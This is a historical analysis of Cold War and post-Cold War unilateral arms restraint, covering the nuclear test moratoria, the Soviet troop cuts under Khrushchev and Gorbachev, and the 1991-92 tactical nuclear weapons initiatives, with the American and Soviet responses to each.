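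Khrushchev solved this problem for Kennedy. At the end of August the Soviet Union announced that it would test again, and it exploded the first bomb on 1 September. After two more Soviet tests, Kennedy ordered underground tests, which began on 15 September. The Soviet series included a 50-megaton explosion on 30 October, the largest ever. Moscow also lost friends over the tests. TIME reported protests from groups that were usually angry at Washington, and quoted a Nigerian union leader who pointed out that the Russians had supported his campaign against the French tests.

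American officials correctly accused Moscow of preparing these explosions while its diplomats were still negotiating. A secret intelligence estimate of 7 September, now in the Office of the Historian's *Implications of the Soviet Resumption of Nuclear Testing* (1961), placed the decision to test in late July but noted that work at the test sites had been under way for many months. The American Institute of Physics history *Nuclear Testing & Conscience* also dates Khrushchev's decision to July, when he announced it at a Kremlin meeting where only the bomb designer Andrei Sakharov openly objected. The pace of the tests is further evidence of early preparation, since the weapons scientist John Foster, in the foreword to Ogle's *An Account of the Return to Nuclear Weapons Testing* (1985), counts 45 Soviet explosions in 65 days, too many to have been prepared in a month.

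But preparing to test did not break the halt, which covered only explosions. Kennedy himself had ordered preparations in July for tests no earlier than 1962. US intelligence analysts had concluded in April that the Soviet Union was unlikely to have tested in secret, because exposure would have been so damaging. They also described the work at the Soviet sites as "contingent". They thought Soviet leaders had expected the Americans to resume first and take the blame, and had realised only in July or August that the Americans were not about to resume.

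The more serious charge is that Moscow never meant to stop and used the halt as cover. Some Western observers suspected this in 1958. It fits the facts less well, since the Soviet Union also went almost three years without tests that its generals increasingly wanted. They particularly wanted to develop warheads that could shoot down missiles and to get more explosive power from less nuclear material. The Berlin crisis then gave Khrushchev a political reason to agree.

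The United States suffered mostly because it was not ready to resume testing. It had dismantled most of its testing equipment in Nevada and the Pacific after 1958, and Foster describes the return to testing as "technically agonizing" and very expensive. The first American explosion of September 1961 yielded only 2.6 kilotons, which disappointed Kennedy, and atmospheric tests did not resume until April 1962. Even so, American and British experts judged in December 1961 that the United States was still ahead overall, but that the Soviet Union could overtake it in two or three years if the Americans did not test in the atmosphere.

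This was a disadvantage of the halt, but keeping test crews and equipment ready would have prevented much of it. However, such readiness also makes a halt look insincere, as the Soviet preparations did. Early in 1962 Kennedy tried to address this problem by demanding inspections for test preparations as well as for tests, according to TIME's *The Atom Decision to Test*. The Soviet Union was unlikely to agree, since it would not accept enough inspections even for tests.

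### Kennedy's pledge and the treaty of 1963

The United States and the Soviet Union tested more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962. In a speech at American University in June 1963, Kennedy promised that the United States would not test in the atmosphere as long as other states did not. Khrushchev called it the best speech by any president since Roosevelt. Negotiators met in Moscow in July, and on 5 August both countries and Britain signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which forbids tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space.

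The pledge was probably less effective than its timing suggests. The United States gave up little by making it, since it had just completed a large test series in the Pacific and could continue testing underground. It had also proposed a limited treaty in 1959, 1961 and 1962, and Khrushchev had refused each time. By the summer of 1963, the Cuban missile crisis had frightened both governments, and Khrushchev's quarrel with China had become so bitter that he may have welcomed a treaty that isolated Beijing. Sakharov had also been urging Soviet leaders to accept a limited ban because of the deaths he expected from fallout. Kennedy's speech helped Khrushchev agree, but it was probably not the main reason he did.

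The treaty also avoided the dispute over inspections that had defeated the wider negotiations. By early 1963 the United States was asking for eight to ten inspections a year, and Kennedy had privately authorised his negotiator to settle for five. The Soviet Union would accept no more than three. Khrushchev thought the inspectors would be spies and later wrote that they would have found his country "in a relatively weak position". A ban on tests above ground needed no inspectors, because each side could detect such tests from a distance.

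Some of Kennedy's advisers thought a ban was worth having even without reliable verification. Canfil (2020), in *Trump's Nuclear Test Would Risk Everything to Gain Nothing*, found an internal report in which Harold Brown of the Pentagon and William Foster, head of the arms control agency, weighed the damage that cheating could do. They accepted that Soviet scientists might improve their battlefield weapons with small secret tests. But they concluded that a ban would serve the United States even if Moscow was certain to cheat, because it would preserve the American lead in larger weapons, which mattered more. This argument only works for the country that is ahead, and only if secret work cannot close the gap in the larger weapons.

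The treaty greatly reduced fallout, but it did not slow the arms race much. The Joint Chiefs of Staff supported it only on conditions that included further testing, and underground tests became routine. France and China refused to sign. China exploded its first bomb in 1964 and tested in the atmosphere until 1980, so the example of the two strongest powers did not restrain the countries trying to catch up with them.

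### Gorbachev's 19 months without tests

Two treaties of the 1970s limited the size of underground nuclear explosions, but the United States had ratified neither by 1985. On 10 June that year Gorbachev wrote to President Ronald Reagan proposing a joint halt to all tests. Seven weeks later he announced that the Soviet Union would stop testing on its own from 6 August, the anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima. He renewed the halt four times, once in his speech after the Chernobyl nuclear accident. Bidgood and Revill report that the United States carried out more than 20 tests in the 19 months before the Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987.

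The memory of 1961 was one of several reasons Reagan's officials refused to join in. Jack Matlock, who worked on Soviet affairs in the White House and later became ambassador to Moscow, recalled that many of his colleagues were determined "never to be taken in again". Foster made the same connection in his foreword, written in September 1985, when Moscow claimed to be observing a new halt. He warned that the Soviet Union could prepare elaborate tests in secret, while American politics made this very hard for the United States. His warning mattered most for tests in the atmosphere, which the 1963 treaty had banned. For underground tests, the United States had an active site in Nevada and could have kept its crews there through a short halt.

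The two countries were also at different stages of building new weapons. Since 1981 Reagan had revived the B-1 bomber and planned to deploy the MX missile and to put nuclear cruise missiles on submarines. Soviet modernisation had begun earlier and had slowed by 1985. Some American officials believed that the Soviet Union had conducted unusually many tests just before stopping. Reagan told reporters that the Soviets had "finished their tests" and wanted to keep the Americans from catching up. He was exaggerating, since the Soviet Union later resumed testing, but a halt would have interfered more with American plans than with Soviet ones.

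Missile defence made the difference larger. Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative researched ways to shoot down incoming missiles, and some of the proposed weapons could not be developed without nuclear explosions. American officials suspected that Gorbachev's real aim was to block the programme, and they were at least partly right. A Soviet paper written before his 1986 summit with Reagan in Reykjavik discussed how limits on testing could hold back American work on directed-energy and space weapons. The halt could still have been sincere, since a government can want fewer nuclear weapons and also want to stop a rival's new ones. But its likely effect on missile defence research gave Reagan a good reason not to join it.

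The way Gorbachev announced the halt also counted against him. He wrote to Reagan only a day before he told the world, which Matlock called typical Soviet procedure when Moscow expected no agreement. Robert McFarlane, the national security adviser, called it a "grandstand call". The Americans behaved similarly. When the letter arrived, they hurried to get ahead of Gorbachev's announcement by publicly inviting Soviet experts to measure a test in Nevada. The Soviet news agency dismissed the invitation as a distraction. Bidgood and Revill suggest that states discuss such steps in private first, but Gorbachev had already proposed a joint halt privately in June, without success.

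Announcing the halt more tactfully would probably have changed little. In December 1985 Reagan concluded that the United States would have to test for as long as it relied on nuclear weapons for its security. That reason would have applied to any Soviet halt, however long it lasted. Nor did the United States exploit the halt. It kept testing new weapons that it had planned years earlier and would have tested anyway.

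### The joint verification experiment of 1988

Supporters of unilateral steps argue that the halt had benefits later. In 1988 American and Soviet scientists visited each other's test sites and then measured explosions there in the Joint Verification Experiment. This helped the two governments agree on how to check compliance with the two treaties of the 1970s, which they ratified in 1990.

Bidgood and Revill make a modest version of this claim, that the halt helped put limits on testing back on the agenda. The dates give this some support. Soviet and US experts met six times between July 1986 and July 1987, beginning while the halt was in force, and in September 1987 the two governments agreed to start full negotiations. Bidgood and Revill also cite Alan Collins, a scholar of international relations, who argues that Gorbachev's persistence began to wear down Western distrust. Others they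 cite found that the halt improved the Soviet Union's image among the American public, US allies and a few of Reagan's officials.

But the experiment was closer to Reagan's idea than to Gorbachev's. Reagan had proposed exchange visits to test sites in September 1984, before Gorbachev came to power, and repeated the invitation in 1985. He wanted better ways to measure explosions so that the existing treaties could work, while Gorbachev wanted to end testing. By 1988 both countries were testing again, and the Soviet Union had accepted the kind of cooperation the Americans had been offering.

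The halt could still have helped by making it easier for Gorbachev's opponents at home to accept foreign scientists, or by persuading some Americans that he was serious. There is little direct evidence for either, and relations were improving for other reasons, including the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. The halt did not get the United States to give up any tests, but it probably made the experiment somewhat more likely or brought it forward a little.

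### The halts of 1991 to 1996

In October 1991 Gorbachev declared another halt, this time for a year, as part of his reply to Bush's nuclear cuts. The promise was easy to make because the Soviet Union had not tested since October 1990, and Kazakhstan had closed the main Soviet test site in August 1991 after years of local protest. When the Soviet Union broke up that December, Russia inherited the halt and kept extending it. France suspended its own tests in April 1992.

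The United States kept testing until September 1992. Congress then passed a law that stopped American tests for nine months. The law permitted up to 15 more tests before the end of September 1996, mostly to check the safety of existing warheads, and banned testing after that unless another country tested. Bush disliked the restriction but signed it in October because it was attached to a spending bill he was unwilling to veto. His successor, Bill Clinton, extended the halt and conducted none of the 15 permitted tests.

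The American halt is the best example in the history of testing of one state following another's restraint, although the Soviet halt was only part of the cause. Because neither Russia nor France was testing, members of Congress could vote to stop without letting the United States fall behind. That vote would have been much harder if Russia had still been testing. But the end of the Cold War had also removed most of the need for new warheads, and the United States had less to learn from further tests than any other country, having conducted 1,054 between 1945 and 1992 by Canfil's count.

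The American law also ended British testing, because Britain had no test site of its own and had carried out all its tests in Nevada since the early 1960s. The British government had not wanted to stop, which shows that a country that depends on another's facilities can be forced into a halt against its government's wishes.

China kept testing through the American and Russian halts until July 1996, when it announced its own moratorium. France broke its halt in September 1995 and carried out six tests in the South Pacific, despite protests and boycotts, before stopping for good in January 1996. President Jacques Chirac said that France needed the data to maintain its weapons without further explosions. Both countries finished the tests they wanted and then accepted a ban, much as the Soviet Union and the United States had finished their own series before stopping in 1958. The American halt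 did not lead either country to stop before it was ready, but neither appears to have tested more because of it, so it is hard to call this exploitation.

All five countries signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in September 1996. It forbids nuclear explosions anywhere, including underground, and provides for a worldwide monitoring system and on-site inspections. Better instruments had made a test ban easier to enforce than in Khrushchev's time. By 2003, according to Burr and Montford, scientists could detect tests above one kiloton with high probability. Diplomats would have struggled to negotiate the treaty while the two largest nuclear powers were still testing, though the halts alone did not produce it.

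### American and Russian positions since 1996

The treaty has never entered into force because it needs ratification by specific countries, including the United States and China. The US Senate rejected it in October 1999. Steiner reports that opponents worried about keeping American warheads reliable without tests and about detecting cheating. India and Pakistan tested in 1998, and North Korea has tested several times since 2006. The United States and Russia have nevertheless gone more than three decades without testing. This supports Cleobury's argument that moratoria become harder to abandon with age. But the American moratorium also lasted because US weapons laboratories learned to check old warheads with computer simulations.

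Political support for the suspension has weakened. In 2020 American officials discussed resuming tests after alleging that Russia and China had probably carried out very small ones. Canfil notes that the officials produced no evidence, and both countries denied it. Russia had ratified the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 2000, but in November 2023 President Vladimir Putin withdrew the ratification, saying he was matching the American position. Russia remains a signatory and says it will not test unless the United States does.

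In October 2025 President Donald Trump said he had ordered the United States to start testing its nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. His energy secretary said a few days later that the plans involved no nuclear explosions. Putin nevertheless told his officials to draft proposals on possible preparations for Russian tests. Neither country had carried out an announced nuclear explosion by the end of that year. The argument continues partly because very small tests have long been hard to detect, so a government that suspects its rival of cheating can present its own return to testing as a response.

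## Partial cuts in Soviet conventional forces

The two Soviet leaders who halted nuclear tests, Khrushchev and Gorbachev, also cut their armies without waiting for NATO. Conventional forces (troops, tanks, aircraft and ships that fight without nuclear weapons) were the Soviet Union's main military advantage in Europe, and both leaders gave up only part of it. Khrushchev discharged far more soldiers than Gorbachev but got almost nothing in return. Within two years of Gorbachev announcing his cuts, NATO had signed a treaty limiting conventional forces across Europe.

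### Khrushchev's cuts of 1955 to 1960

The Soviet government announced troop cuts of 640,000 in August 1955, 1.2 million in May 1956, 300,000 in January 1958 and another 1.2 million on 14 January 1960. Khrushchev said that Soviet forces had numbered 5.76 million in 1955 and stood at 3.62 million when he announced the last cut, which would have left 2.4 million.

Khrushchev's public total for 1955 was almost a million too high, according to Soviet documents. *Getting Your Message Across* (Bowen 2021), a dissertation on how American officials judged Soviet gestures, uses figures that the political scientist Matthew Evangelista found in the archives. Soviet forces numbered 5.4 million when Stalin died in 1953, and their authorised strength was already down to 4.8 million in 1955, so some of the cuts had happened before Khrushchev announced any. The actual reduction from 1953 to the start of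 1960 was still about 1.8 million, a third of the force.

Khrushchev explained his reasons to the party leadership in a secret memorandum, the *Copy of a Note from N. S. Khrushchev to the CPSU CC* (1959). He wanted to cut another million to a million and a half men even if no other country did the same. He argued that nuclear missiles could now destroy any attacker in Europe, so it was irrational to keep a huge army as well, and that the army was holding back the economy. He expected some colleagues to object that the enemy was not disarming, and replied that this would do no harm because large armies would drain the budgets of the countries that kept them.

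Khrushchev was exaggerating Soviet strength. Bowen counts only four operational intercontinental missiles at the time. Evangelista observes that Soviet supporters of arms control often had to base their case on Soviet strength to persuade critics at home. The generals were not persuaded, and the 1960 cut would have ended the careers of 250,000 officers. Khrushchev strengthened the party's political officers in the army to keep it loyal.

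### American doubts

American officials dismissed the first two cuts. The Soviet Union had never published the size of its forces, so nobody in Washington could tell how many soldiers had left or remained. Eisenhower thought Moscow was only imitating his own policy of relying on nuclear weapons and shrinking the army. Dulles believed that the Soviet Union could not afford such large forces and that it wanted to weaken the case for rearming West Germany. He also pointed out that discharged soldiers keep their training, so an army of 2.5 million could quickly grow to 10 million if it had enough weapons.

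Much of this was right. Khrushchev did want to save money, and he predicted in his memorandum that Soviet prestige would grow "immeasurably in the eyes of all peoples". But his motives made no difference to whether discharged soldiers were available for an invasion. According to Bowen, Evangelista also found that the Soviet labour shortage was not severe enough to force the cuts. Dulles's point about recalling soldiers was a better reason for caution.

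By 1960 the Americans were much more willing to believe Khrushchev. The CIA's *Some Implications of Khrushchev's Speech to the Supreme Soviet* (1960) accepted his figure of 3.62 million for the size of the Soviet armed forces, although the agency's own estimate had been about 640,000 higher, a difference as large as the 1955 cut. It predicted that he would carry out the new reduction unless a serious crisis intervened, and said the reduction made "good military sense". Over the next year American intelligence observed the Soviet army shrink from 175 divisions to about 140, at least half of them below full strength.

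The United States still offered nothing in return. Khrushchev had boasted about missiles in the speech announcing the cut, and Allen Dulles, the CIA director, called it "a very tough speech", according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 432d Meeting of the National Security Council* (1960). The CIA's *The Impact of Khrushchev's Troop-Cut Speech on Soviet Military Doctrine* (1960) noted that Soviet officers were now describing the rocket forces as the main branch of the military. Eisenhower's advisers soon went back to discussing missiles and inspections. In May 1960 the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane, and a summit in Paris collapsed.

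Khrushchev suspended the reductions on 8 July 1961. According to *Tough Talk from Khrushchev*, a short retrospective news item from Real Time 1960s, he said that the Western military build-up over Berlin had "compelled" him to do so. He was largely responsible for that build-up, because he had started the crisis in 1958 by demanding that Western forces leave West Berlin. The halt also showed how easily he could stop a partial cut. A 1960 estimate in the CIA's files had predicted that most of the reduction would fall on the army, partly because army units could be restored most quickly.

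### Evangelista's argument

Evangelista (1990), in *Cooperation Theory and Disarmament Negotiations in the 1950s*, suggests that there was no response because the United States did not want an agreement. In the disarmament talks he studied, the two sides had come close to agreeing on the main terms of a treaty by May 1955.

Theorists often describe arms races as a Prisoners' Dilemma, a game in which both players would be better off disarming together but each is tempted to cheat and fears being cheated. Reassurance can help, particularly if the players meet repeatedly. After reading declassified American documents, Evangelista concluded that the two governments were playing a different game, called Deadlock. The table ranks the outcomes from the American point of view.

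| Preference | Prisoners' Dilemma | Deadlock |
|---|---|---|
| Best | Only the Soviet Union disarms | Only the Soviet Union disarms |
| Second | Both disarm | Both stay armed |
| Third | Both stay armed | Both disarm |
| Worst | Only the United States disarms | Only the United States disarms |

In Deadlock a concession doesn't help, because the rival would rather stay armed even if it trusted the other side completely. Evangelista thinks theories of tit-for-tat miss this because they treat each state as a single person and ignore the groups at home that want more weapons. He also doubts explanations that blame the failure on the prejudices of individual leaders. His argument challenges GRIT, which tries to overcome mistrust with a series of friendly steps.

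Evangelista's evidence concerns the negotiations more than the troop cuts. Bowen explains the American response to the 1956 cut differently, arguing that officials misread a sincere gesture because they thought economic weakness had forced it on Moscow. Officials understood the 1960 cut fairly well and still didn't respond, which fits Evangelista's explanation better. But by then they may simply have been more worried about missiles, a threat that a smaller Soviet army did little to reduce.

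There is little sign that the United States exploited the cuts, and they seem to have had almost no effect on what it built. The United States was already building the nuclear forces that Eisenhower's strategy depended on, and the Western build-up of 1961 was a reaction to the Berlin crisis.

### Gorbachev's speech of December 1988

Gorbachev and his generals knew how badly Khrushchev's reforms had ended. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, chief of the general staff, and much of the party leadership opposed unilateral cuts. Gorbachev won their consent by outlining his plan without giving numbers. *The Soviet Turn Toward Conventional Force Reduction* (Gelman 1989), a RAND Corporation study, describes a continuing struggle in Moscow over how far to cut and how to reorganise the army for defence.

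On 7 December 1988 Gorbachev told the United Nations that Soviet forces would shrink by 500,000 troops within two years. The text in the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. Address* (1988) shows that this cut did not depend on the conventional forces talks then under way in Vienna. He also promised to remove 10,000 tanks, 8,500 artillery pieces and 800 combat aircraft from Eastern Europe and the western Soviet Union, according to the World Socialist Movement's *The Gorbachev Cuts*.

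The choice of units was at least as important as the totals. NATO mainly feared a sudden attack across Germany, led by tanks. In his *Speech to the United Nations* (1988), Gorbachev promised to withdraw six tank divisions from East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary and disband them by 1991. He also promised to withdraw assault landing troops and units trained to cross rivers under fire, which an army needs much more for attack than for defence. The Los Angeles Times' *Pursuing Breathing Space With Unilateral Arms Cuts* put the cuts at more than 40 per cent of the Soviet tank divisions in the region but only 10 per cent of the troops, or 50,000 out of about 500,000.

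The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank in Washington, reasonably asked in *Responding to the Gorbachev Announcement* whether Moscow would discharge combat troops or construction brigades. It also noted that the Soviet Union was running short of recruits and would still have more than twice as many people under arms as the United States. The British government welcomed the cuts but told Parliament that they would only reduce the Warsaw Pact's lead in tanks and artillery from about 3 to 1 to about 2.5 to 1 (Hansard, 1988).

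The Soviet Union did start removing combat forces. The US National Intelligence Council's *Status of Soviet Unilateral Withdrawals* (October 1989) reported that the withdrawals were consistent with Gorbachev's promise and would significantly weaken Soviet forces in Eastern Europe, but warned that the remaining forces were being reorganised and modernised. Every Warsaw Pact ally except Romania announced its own cuts soon after Gorbachev's speech, according to the Council's *The Direction of Change in the Warsaw Pact Soviet Union* (1990). Because these countries were Soviet allies, their cuts provide little evidence of how a rival would respond.

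### NATO's answer

The speech surprised American officials. George H.W. Bush, who became president six weeks later, was in no hurry to respond. The National Security Archive (2018), a research group that publishes declassified documents, describes his team as reluctant to meet Gorbachev even halfway. Bush and his national security adviser, Brent Scowcroft, suspected that Gorbachev was using charm to make the West less vigilant. They also thought hardliners might overthrow him and reverse his policies.

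NATO first responded formally in March 1989, when new talks on conventional forces opened in Vienna. It proposed equal limits for the two alliances, set slightly below what NATO already had, so the Warsaw Pact would have to make most of the cuts. In May, President Bush went further, proposing to include aircraft and helicopters and to limit American and Soviet troops stationed abroad in Europe to 275,000 each. The United States would have had to withdraw about 30,000 troops and the Soviet Union more than 300,000.

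NATO was also arguing about whether to replace its ageing short-range nuclear missile, the Lance. The American and British governments wanted a replacement, but many West Germans objected because missiles with that range would probably land on German soil, East or West. Gorbachev's cuts made the new missile harder to justify, and in May 1989 NATO postponed the decision. Bush cancelled the replacement a year later. By then the Berlin Wall had fallen and several of the countries the missile could reach had elected non-communist governments, so the Soviet cuts were only one cause of the cancellation.

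On 19 November 1990 the members of NATO and the Warsaw Pact signed the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe. It allowed each alliance 20,000 tanks and 20,000 artillery pieces between the Atlantic and the Ural Mountains, and also limited armoured vehicles, combat aircraft and attack helicopters. Governments had to exchange data and admit inspectors. The Soviet Union avoided destroying some of its equipment by moving it east of the Urals before signing. Russia suspended its participation in 2007 and withdrew in 2023.

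NATO made no comparable cut in response to Gorbachev's. It had wanted to reduce Soviet conventional forces since the 1970s, and the two alliances were already preparing the Vienna talks when he announced his cuts. The cuts probably sped up agreement by showing that Moscow would accept unequal reductions.

### Why the responses differed

The size of the cuts can't explain why Gorbachev got the better response. In 1960 Khrushchev promised to discharge a third of his forces, which would have left him with slightly fewer troops than the 2.5 million an official review had just recommended as the minimum for the United States. Gorbachev promised to discharge only a tenth and kept a large lead.

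Gorbachev's cuts were easier to see than the earlier ones, which helped. He named the kinds of unit involved and the countries they would withdraw from, and Western intelligence could watch whole divisions leave. In 1956, nobody outside the Soviet government knew how large the army was before the cut. But visibility mainly helps a rival believe that a cut is real, and the Americans did not respond to the 1960 cut even though they believed it.

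The content of the cuts probably mattered more. Khrushchev reduced manpower while building missiles that could reach American cities, and he suggested in his memorandum keeping transport aircraft ready to fly several divisions to Germany within days. Gorbachev removed the forces NATO feared most, a year after the 1987 treaty had begun to eliminate intermediate-range missiles.

The two leaders also had very different relations with Washington. Khrushchev announced his last cut while his demands over Berlin were unresolved. By December 1988 Gorbachev had held several summits with Reagan and had begun withdrawing from Afghanistan. Bowen argues that American officials believe a gesture when they see a leader taking a political risk at home to make it. They saw such a risk in both 1960 and 1988, so this argument too is better at explaining why they believed the gestures than how they responded.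 The clearest difference is that NATO wanted a deal on conventional forces in 1989, whereas Eisenhower's government had shown little interest in one.

### Economic weakness and the loss of the alliance

An obvious objection is that Gorbachev had to make the cuts and presented them as a choice. HistoryCentral's *Gorbachev Announced Unilateral Troop Cuts* argues that the Soviet Union could no longer maintain its forces, and that the cuts soon stopped mattering because Eastern Europe left Moscow's control. In *Gorbachev demonstrated weakness strength*, a newspaper column published within a week of the speech, Bertram (1988) also saw economic weakness behind the cuts, but thought they showed Gorbachev's authority at home too.

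Saving money was certainly one of Gorbachev's motives for making cuts, but it explains less well which forces he chose to cut. In February 1988 he told his colleagues to weigh security together with living conditions. But a government that only wanted to save money could have started with construction troops or units far from Europe, and would have had no financial reason to pick river-crossing units in East Germany.

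The objection applies more strongly to the treaty. By November 1990 Hungary and Czechoslovakia had already arranged for Soviet troops to leave, and Germany had reunified inside NATO. Much of the Soviet army was going home with or without the treaty, so the 1988 speech played only a limited role in the reductions that followed.

The Warsaw Pact dissolved in July 1991 and the Soviet Union in December, about three years after the speech. The cuts had left about 450,000 Soviet soldiers in Eastern Europe, enough to hold the alliance together by force, but Gorbachev chose not to use them when communist governments fell in 1989. Still, the withdrawals may have encouraged opposition movements by suggesting that Soviet tanks would not rescue those governments. NATO did not use the cuts to attack or to build a larger army, but it gained a great deal politically from the collapse. A state that controls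 its allies by force therefore runs an additional risk when it cuts its army, because its allies may respond before its rival does.

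## Matched cuts in tactical nuclear weapons from 1991

In September 1991 President George H.W. Bush announced that the United States would give up most of its tactical nuclear weapons, whatever the Soviet Union did. Gorbachev promised nearly the same cuts eight days later. These pledges and a second round in January 1992 became known as the Presidential Nuclear Initiatives. None of the earlier unilateral steps had drawn such a quick or full response. But by 1991 both governments had much less use for these weapons, and Soviet officers were worried about keeping theirs safe, so the Soviet Union might have made many of the cuts anyway.

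### The coup and the fear of loose warheads

In August 1991 Soviet hardliners detained Gorbachev in Crimea and tried to seize power. Their coup collapsed within three days, but while it lasted the US government was unsure who controlled the Soviet nuclear arsenal. Corin reports in *Presidential Nuclear Initiatives* that American intelligence noticed "anomalies" in the Soviet missile forces. Bush later said he had not thought a nuclear attack was any more likely during the coup, but he wanted to do more to keep Soviet weapons secure.

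By September it also seemed likely that Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan would become independent and inherit the nuclear weapons on their territory. Tactical warheads worried American officials most because they were smaller than strategic warheads, more widely scattered and easier to transport (Koch 2018, *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991-1992*).

The Soviet military had the same worry. Sokov and Potter's *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives, 1991-1992* describes how the Popular Front of Azerbaijan, an opposition coalition with an armed wing, tried and failed to seize nuclear weapons in the early 1990s. Before the coup, the military had moved tactical weapons out of most of the republics. Corin therefore considers many of the American fears exaggerated in hindsight, though Bush's advisers lacked it when he asked them for proposals in early September.

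Bush had other reasons for the cuts. A study for Colin Powell, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, had recommended scrapping nuclear artillery because it was expensive and trouble-prone, and because more accurate conventional weapons had made it largely obsolete. Scowcroft had wanted nuclear cruise missiles off ships since the mid-1980s. The federal deficit had reached $200 billion, and the Senate had just voted against paying for three of the missiles that Bush then cancelled. Most resistance came from civilians in the Pentagon, who thought nuclear weapons based abroad reassured allies. The Joint Chiefs were ready to destroy all the navy's tactical nuclear weapons, but the civilians insisted on keeping many cruise missile warheads in storage.

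Fuhrmann and Early (2008), in *Following START*, put more weight on Bush himself. They compared the predictions of five theories with the historical record and found that prospect theory explained the initiatives best. It holds that people accept more risk to avoid a loss than to make a gain of the same size. This fits a president who had just seen how easily the Soviet Union might lose control of its weapons. It also fits Koch's recollection, quoted by Bidgood and Revill, that officials could not say no because Bush clearly meant to go ahead. But the military risk was modest, since the United States kept hundreds of nuclear bombs in Europe and most of its strategic forces. The theory also doesn't explain why Gorbachev responded as he did.

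### The American and Soviet announcements

In a televised speech on 27 September, Bush said the United States would destroy all its ground-launched tactical weapons. Koch puts these at about 1,000 artillery shells and 700 Lance missile warheads in Europe, and another 400 of both kinds at home. The navy would remove its tactical weapons from ships, attack submarines and land-based aircraft. Bush also took strategic bombers and some older long-range missiles off alert, so crews no longer kept them ready to launch at short notice.

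None of these steps depended on the Soviet response. Bush invited Moscow to destroy its own ground-launched tactical weapons, take its naval ones ashore, keep its mobile missiles at their bases and stop developing new long-range missiles with several warheads. He also proposed talks on missile defence and warhead security, and an agreement to eliminate all land-based long-range missiles with several warheads. According to Koch, only the talks and this agreement required the Soviet Union to take part.

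A team of American officials flew to Moscow on 5 October to explain the plan and press for a favourable reply. Shortly after they landed, the Soviet Foreign Ministry gave the team's leader the text of the speech Gorbachev would give that evening.

| Weapons | Bush, 27 September 1991 | Gorbachev, 5 October 1991 |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear artillery shells and short-range missile warheads | Destroy all | Destroy all |
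| Nuclear land mines | None left to cut | Destroy all |
| Air-defence warheads | No pledge | Put all in central storage, destroy some |
| Tactical weapons of the navy | Withdraw all, destroy many, store the rest | Withdraw all, destroy some, store the rest |
| Strategic bombers | Take off alert | Take off alert, store their weapons |
| Land-based long-range missiles | Take those due for elimination under START I off alert | Take 503 off alert |
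| Weapons in development | Cancel two mobile missiles and a short-range missile for bombers | Cancel a small mobile missile and a short-range missile for bombers |

Gorbachev accepted only part of what Bush had asked for. Bush wanted him to destroy all his air-defence warheads, but he agreed to destroy only some. He confined missiles carried on trains to their bases but made no such promise about those carried on trucks. He also ignored Bush's proposed agreement on missiles with several warheads and suggested a treaty to halve strategic forces instead.

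Gorbachev went further than Bush in other ways. He promised to keep 1,000 fewer strategic warheads than START I allowed and suspended nuclear tests for a year. He also proposed a legally binding treaty on tactical weapons, with verification. Sokov and Potter regret that the United States was not prepared to negotiate one before the Soviet Union fell apart. Gorbachev also offered to store the nuclear weapons of his front-line aircraft and eliminate all naval tactical weapons if the United States did the same. Koch thinks Soviet leaders probably expected these two offers to fail, since matching the first would have removed the last American nuclear weapons from Europe. NATO did decide in mid-October to reduce its stock of nuclear bombs there, reportedly from about 1,400 to 700.

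By the second round, Boris Yeltsin was leading an independent Russia. On 28 January 1992 Bush announced that the United States would build no more than 20 B-2 bombers and would stop making Peacekeeper missiles and a new warhead for submarine missiles. Yeltsin replied the next day, confirming many of Gorbachev's pledges. He made the vaguest more specific, promising to destroy half of Russia's air-defence warheads, half of its air-launched tactical weapons and a third of its naval ones. He also ended production of two types of bomber. Bush offered further cuts if Russia gave up its land-based missiles with several warheads, and this offer led to START II within a year.

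### How many weapons the two countries withdrew

The total American stockpile fell from 21,392 warheads in December 1990 to 10,979 in December 1994. Koch rounds this to 50 percent and says that the United States made no other reduction this large in so short a time. But her totals include strategic warheads, and the period begins nine months before Bush's speech. The United States had also retired several types of tactical weapon before then, including its nuclear land mines. The initiatives therefore explain much, but not all, of the fall.

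For tactical weapons alone there are only estimates. Corin cites figures from Joshua Handler, a researcher at Princeton University:

| Country | Tactical weapons in 1991 | Tactical weapons in 2001 | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 7,165 | 1,670 | about 5,500 |
| Soviet Union, then Russia | 15,000–21,700 | 3,590 | about 11,400–18,100 |

The uncertainty about the Soviet total is larger than the whole American reduction. Corin estimates that the two countries together withdrew perhaps 17,000 weapons, which matches the low end of Handler's figures. Sokov and Potter give a total of at least 25,000, which is above the high end. But they put the Soviet arsenal at almost 22,000 in 1991 and the Russian one at about 5,000 in the early 2000s, a fall of about 17,000. Adding Handler's figure for the American reduction to that gives about 22,500, so their total looks too high.

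Even some American figures are inconsistent. According to Handler, the United States promised in 1991 to eliminate all 850 of its Lance warheads, but official records show that it had dismantled 1,170 by 1997.

### Did the Soviet Union follow?

Gorbachev's speech was clearly an answer to Bush's, because it came soon afterwards and covered nearly the same weapons. It is harder to tell whether the Soviet Union would have kept these weapons if the United States had kept its own. Alexei Arbatov, a member of the Russian parliament, said in 1999 that the weapons in the Russian pledges were becoming obsolete and would have been scrapped anyway. Koch also notes that Gorbachev claimed credit for some strategic cuts that his military had already planned.

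Chernyaev, Gorbachev's adviser, reported that many senior political and military officials doubted the American offer was genuine and needed persuading to respond. They would hardly have needed persuading if the Soviet Union had been about to scrap the same weapons on its own. According to the National Security Archive, Bush's initiatives took up proposals Gorbachev had made years earlier. Gorbachev had therefore wanted cuts on both sides, but he had kept most of his weapons while the Americans kept theirs. A rival in that position is the most likely to match a unilateral cut. Eisenhower's government, by contrast, may have preferred to stay armed even if Khrushchev disarmed.

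The American step may also have affected what happened to the warheads Moscow was already withdrawing. Koch suggests that the other republics might have refused to hand over weapons that would enlarge Russia's arsenal. They had less reason to object if Russia would destroy the warheads as part of an arrangement with the United States. She offers this only as a probable motive for Gorbachev's promise to destroy so many weapons instead of just moving them.

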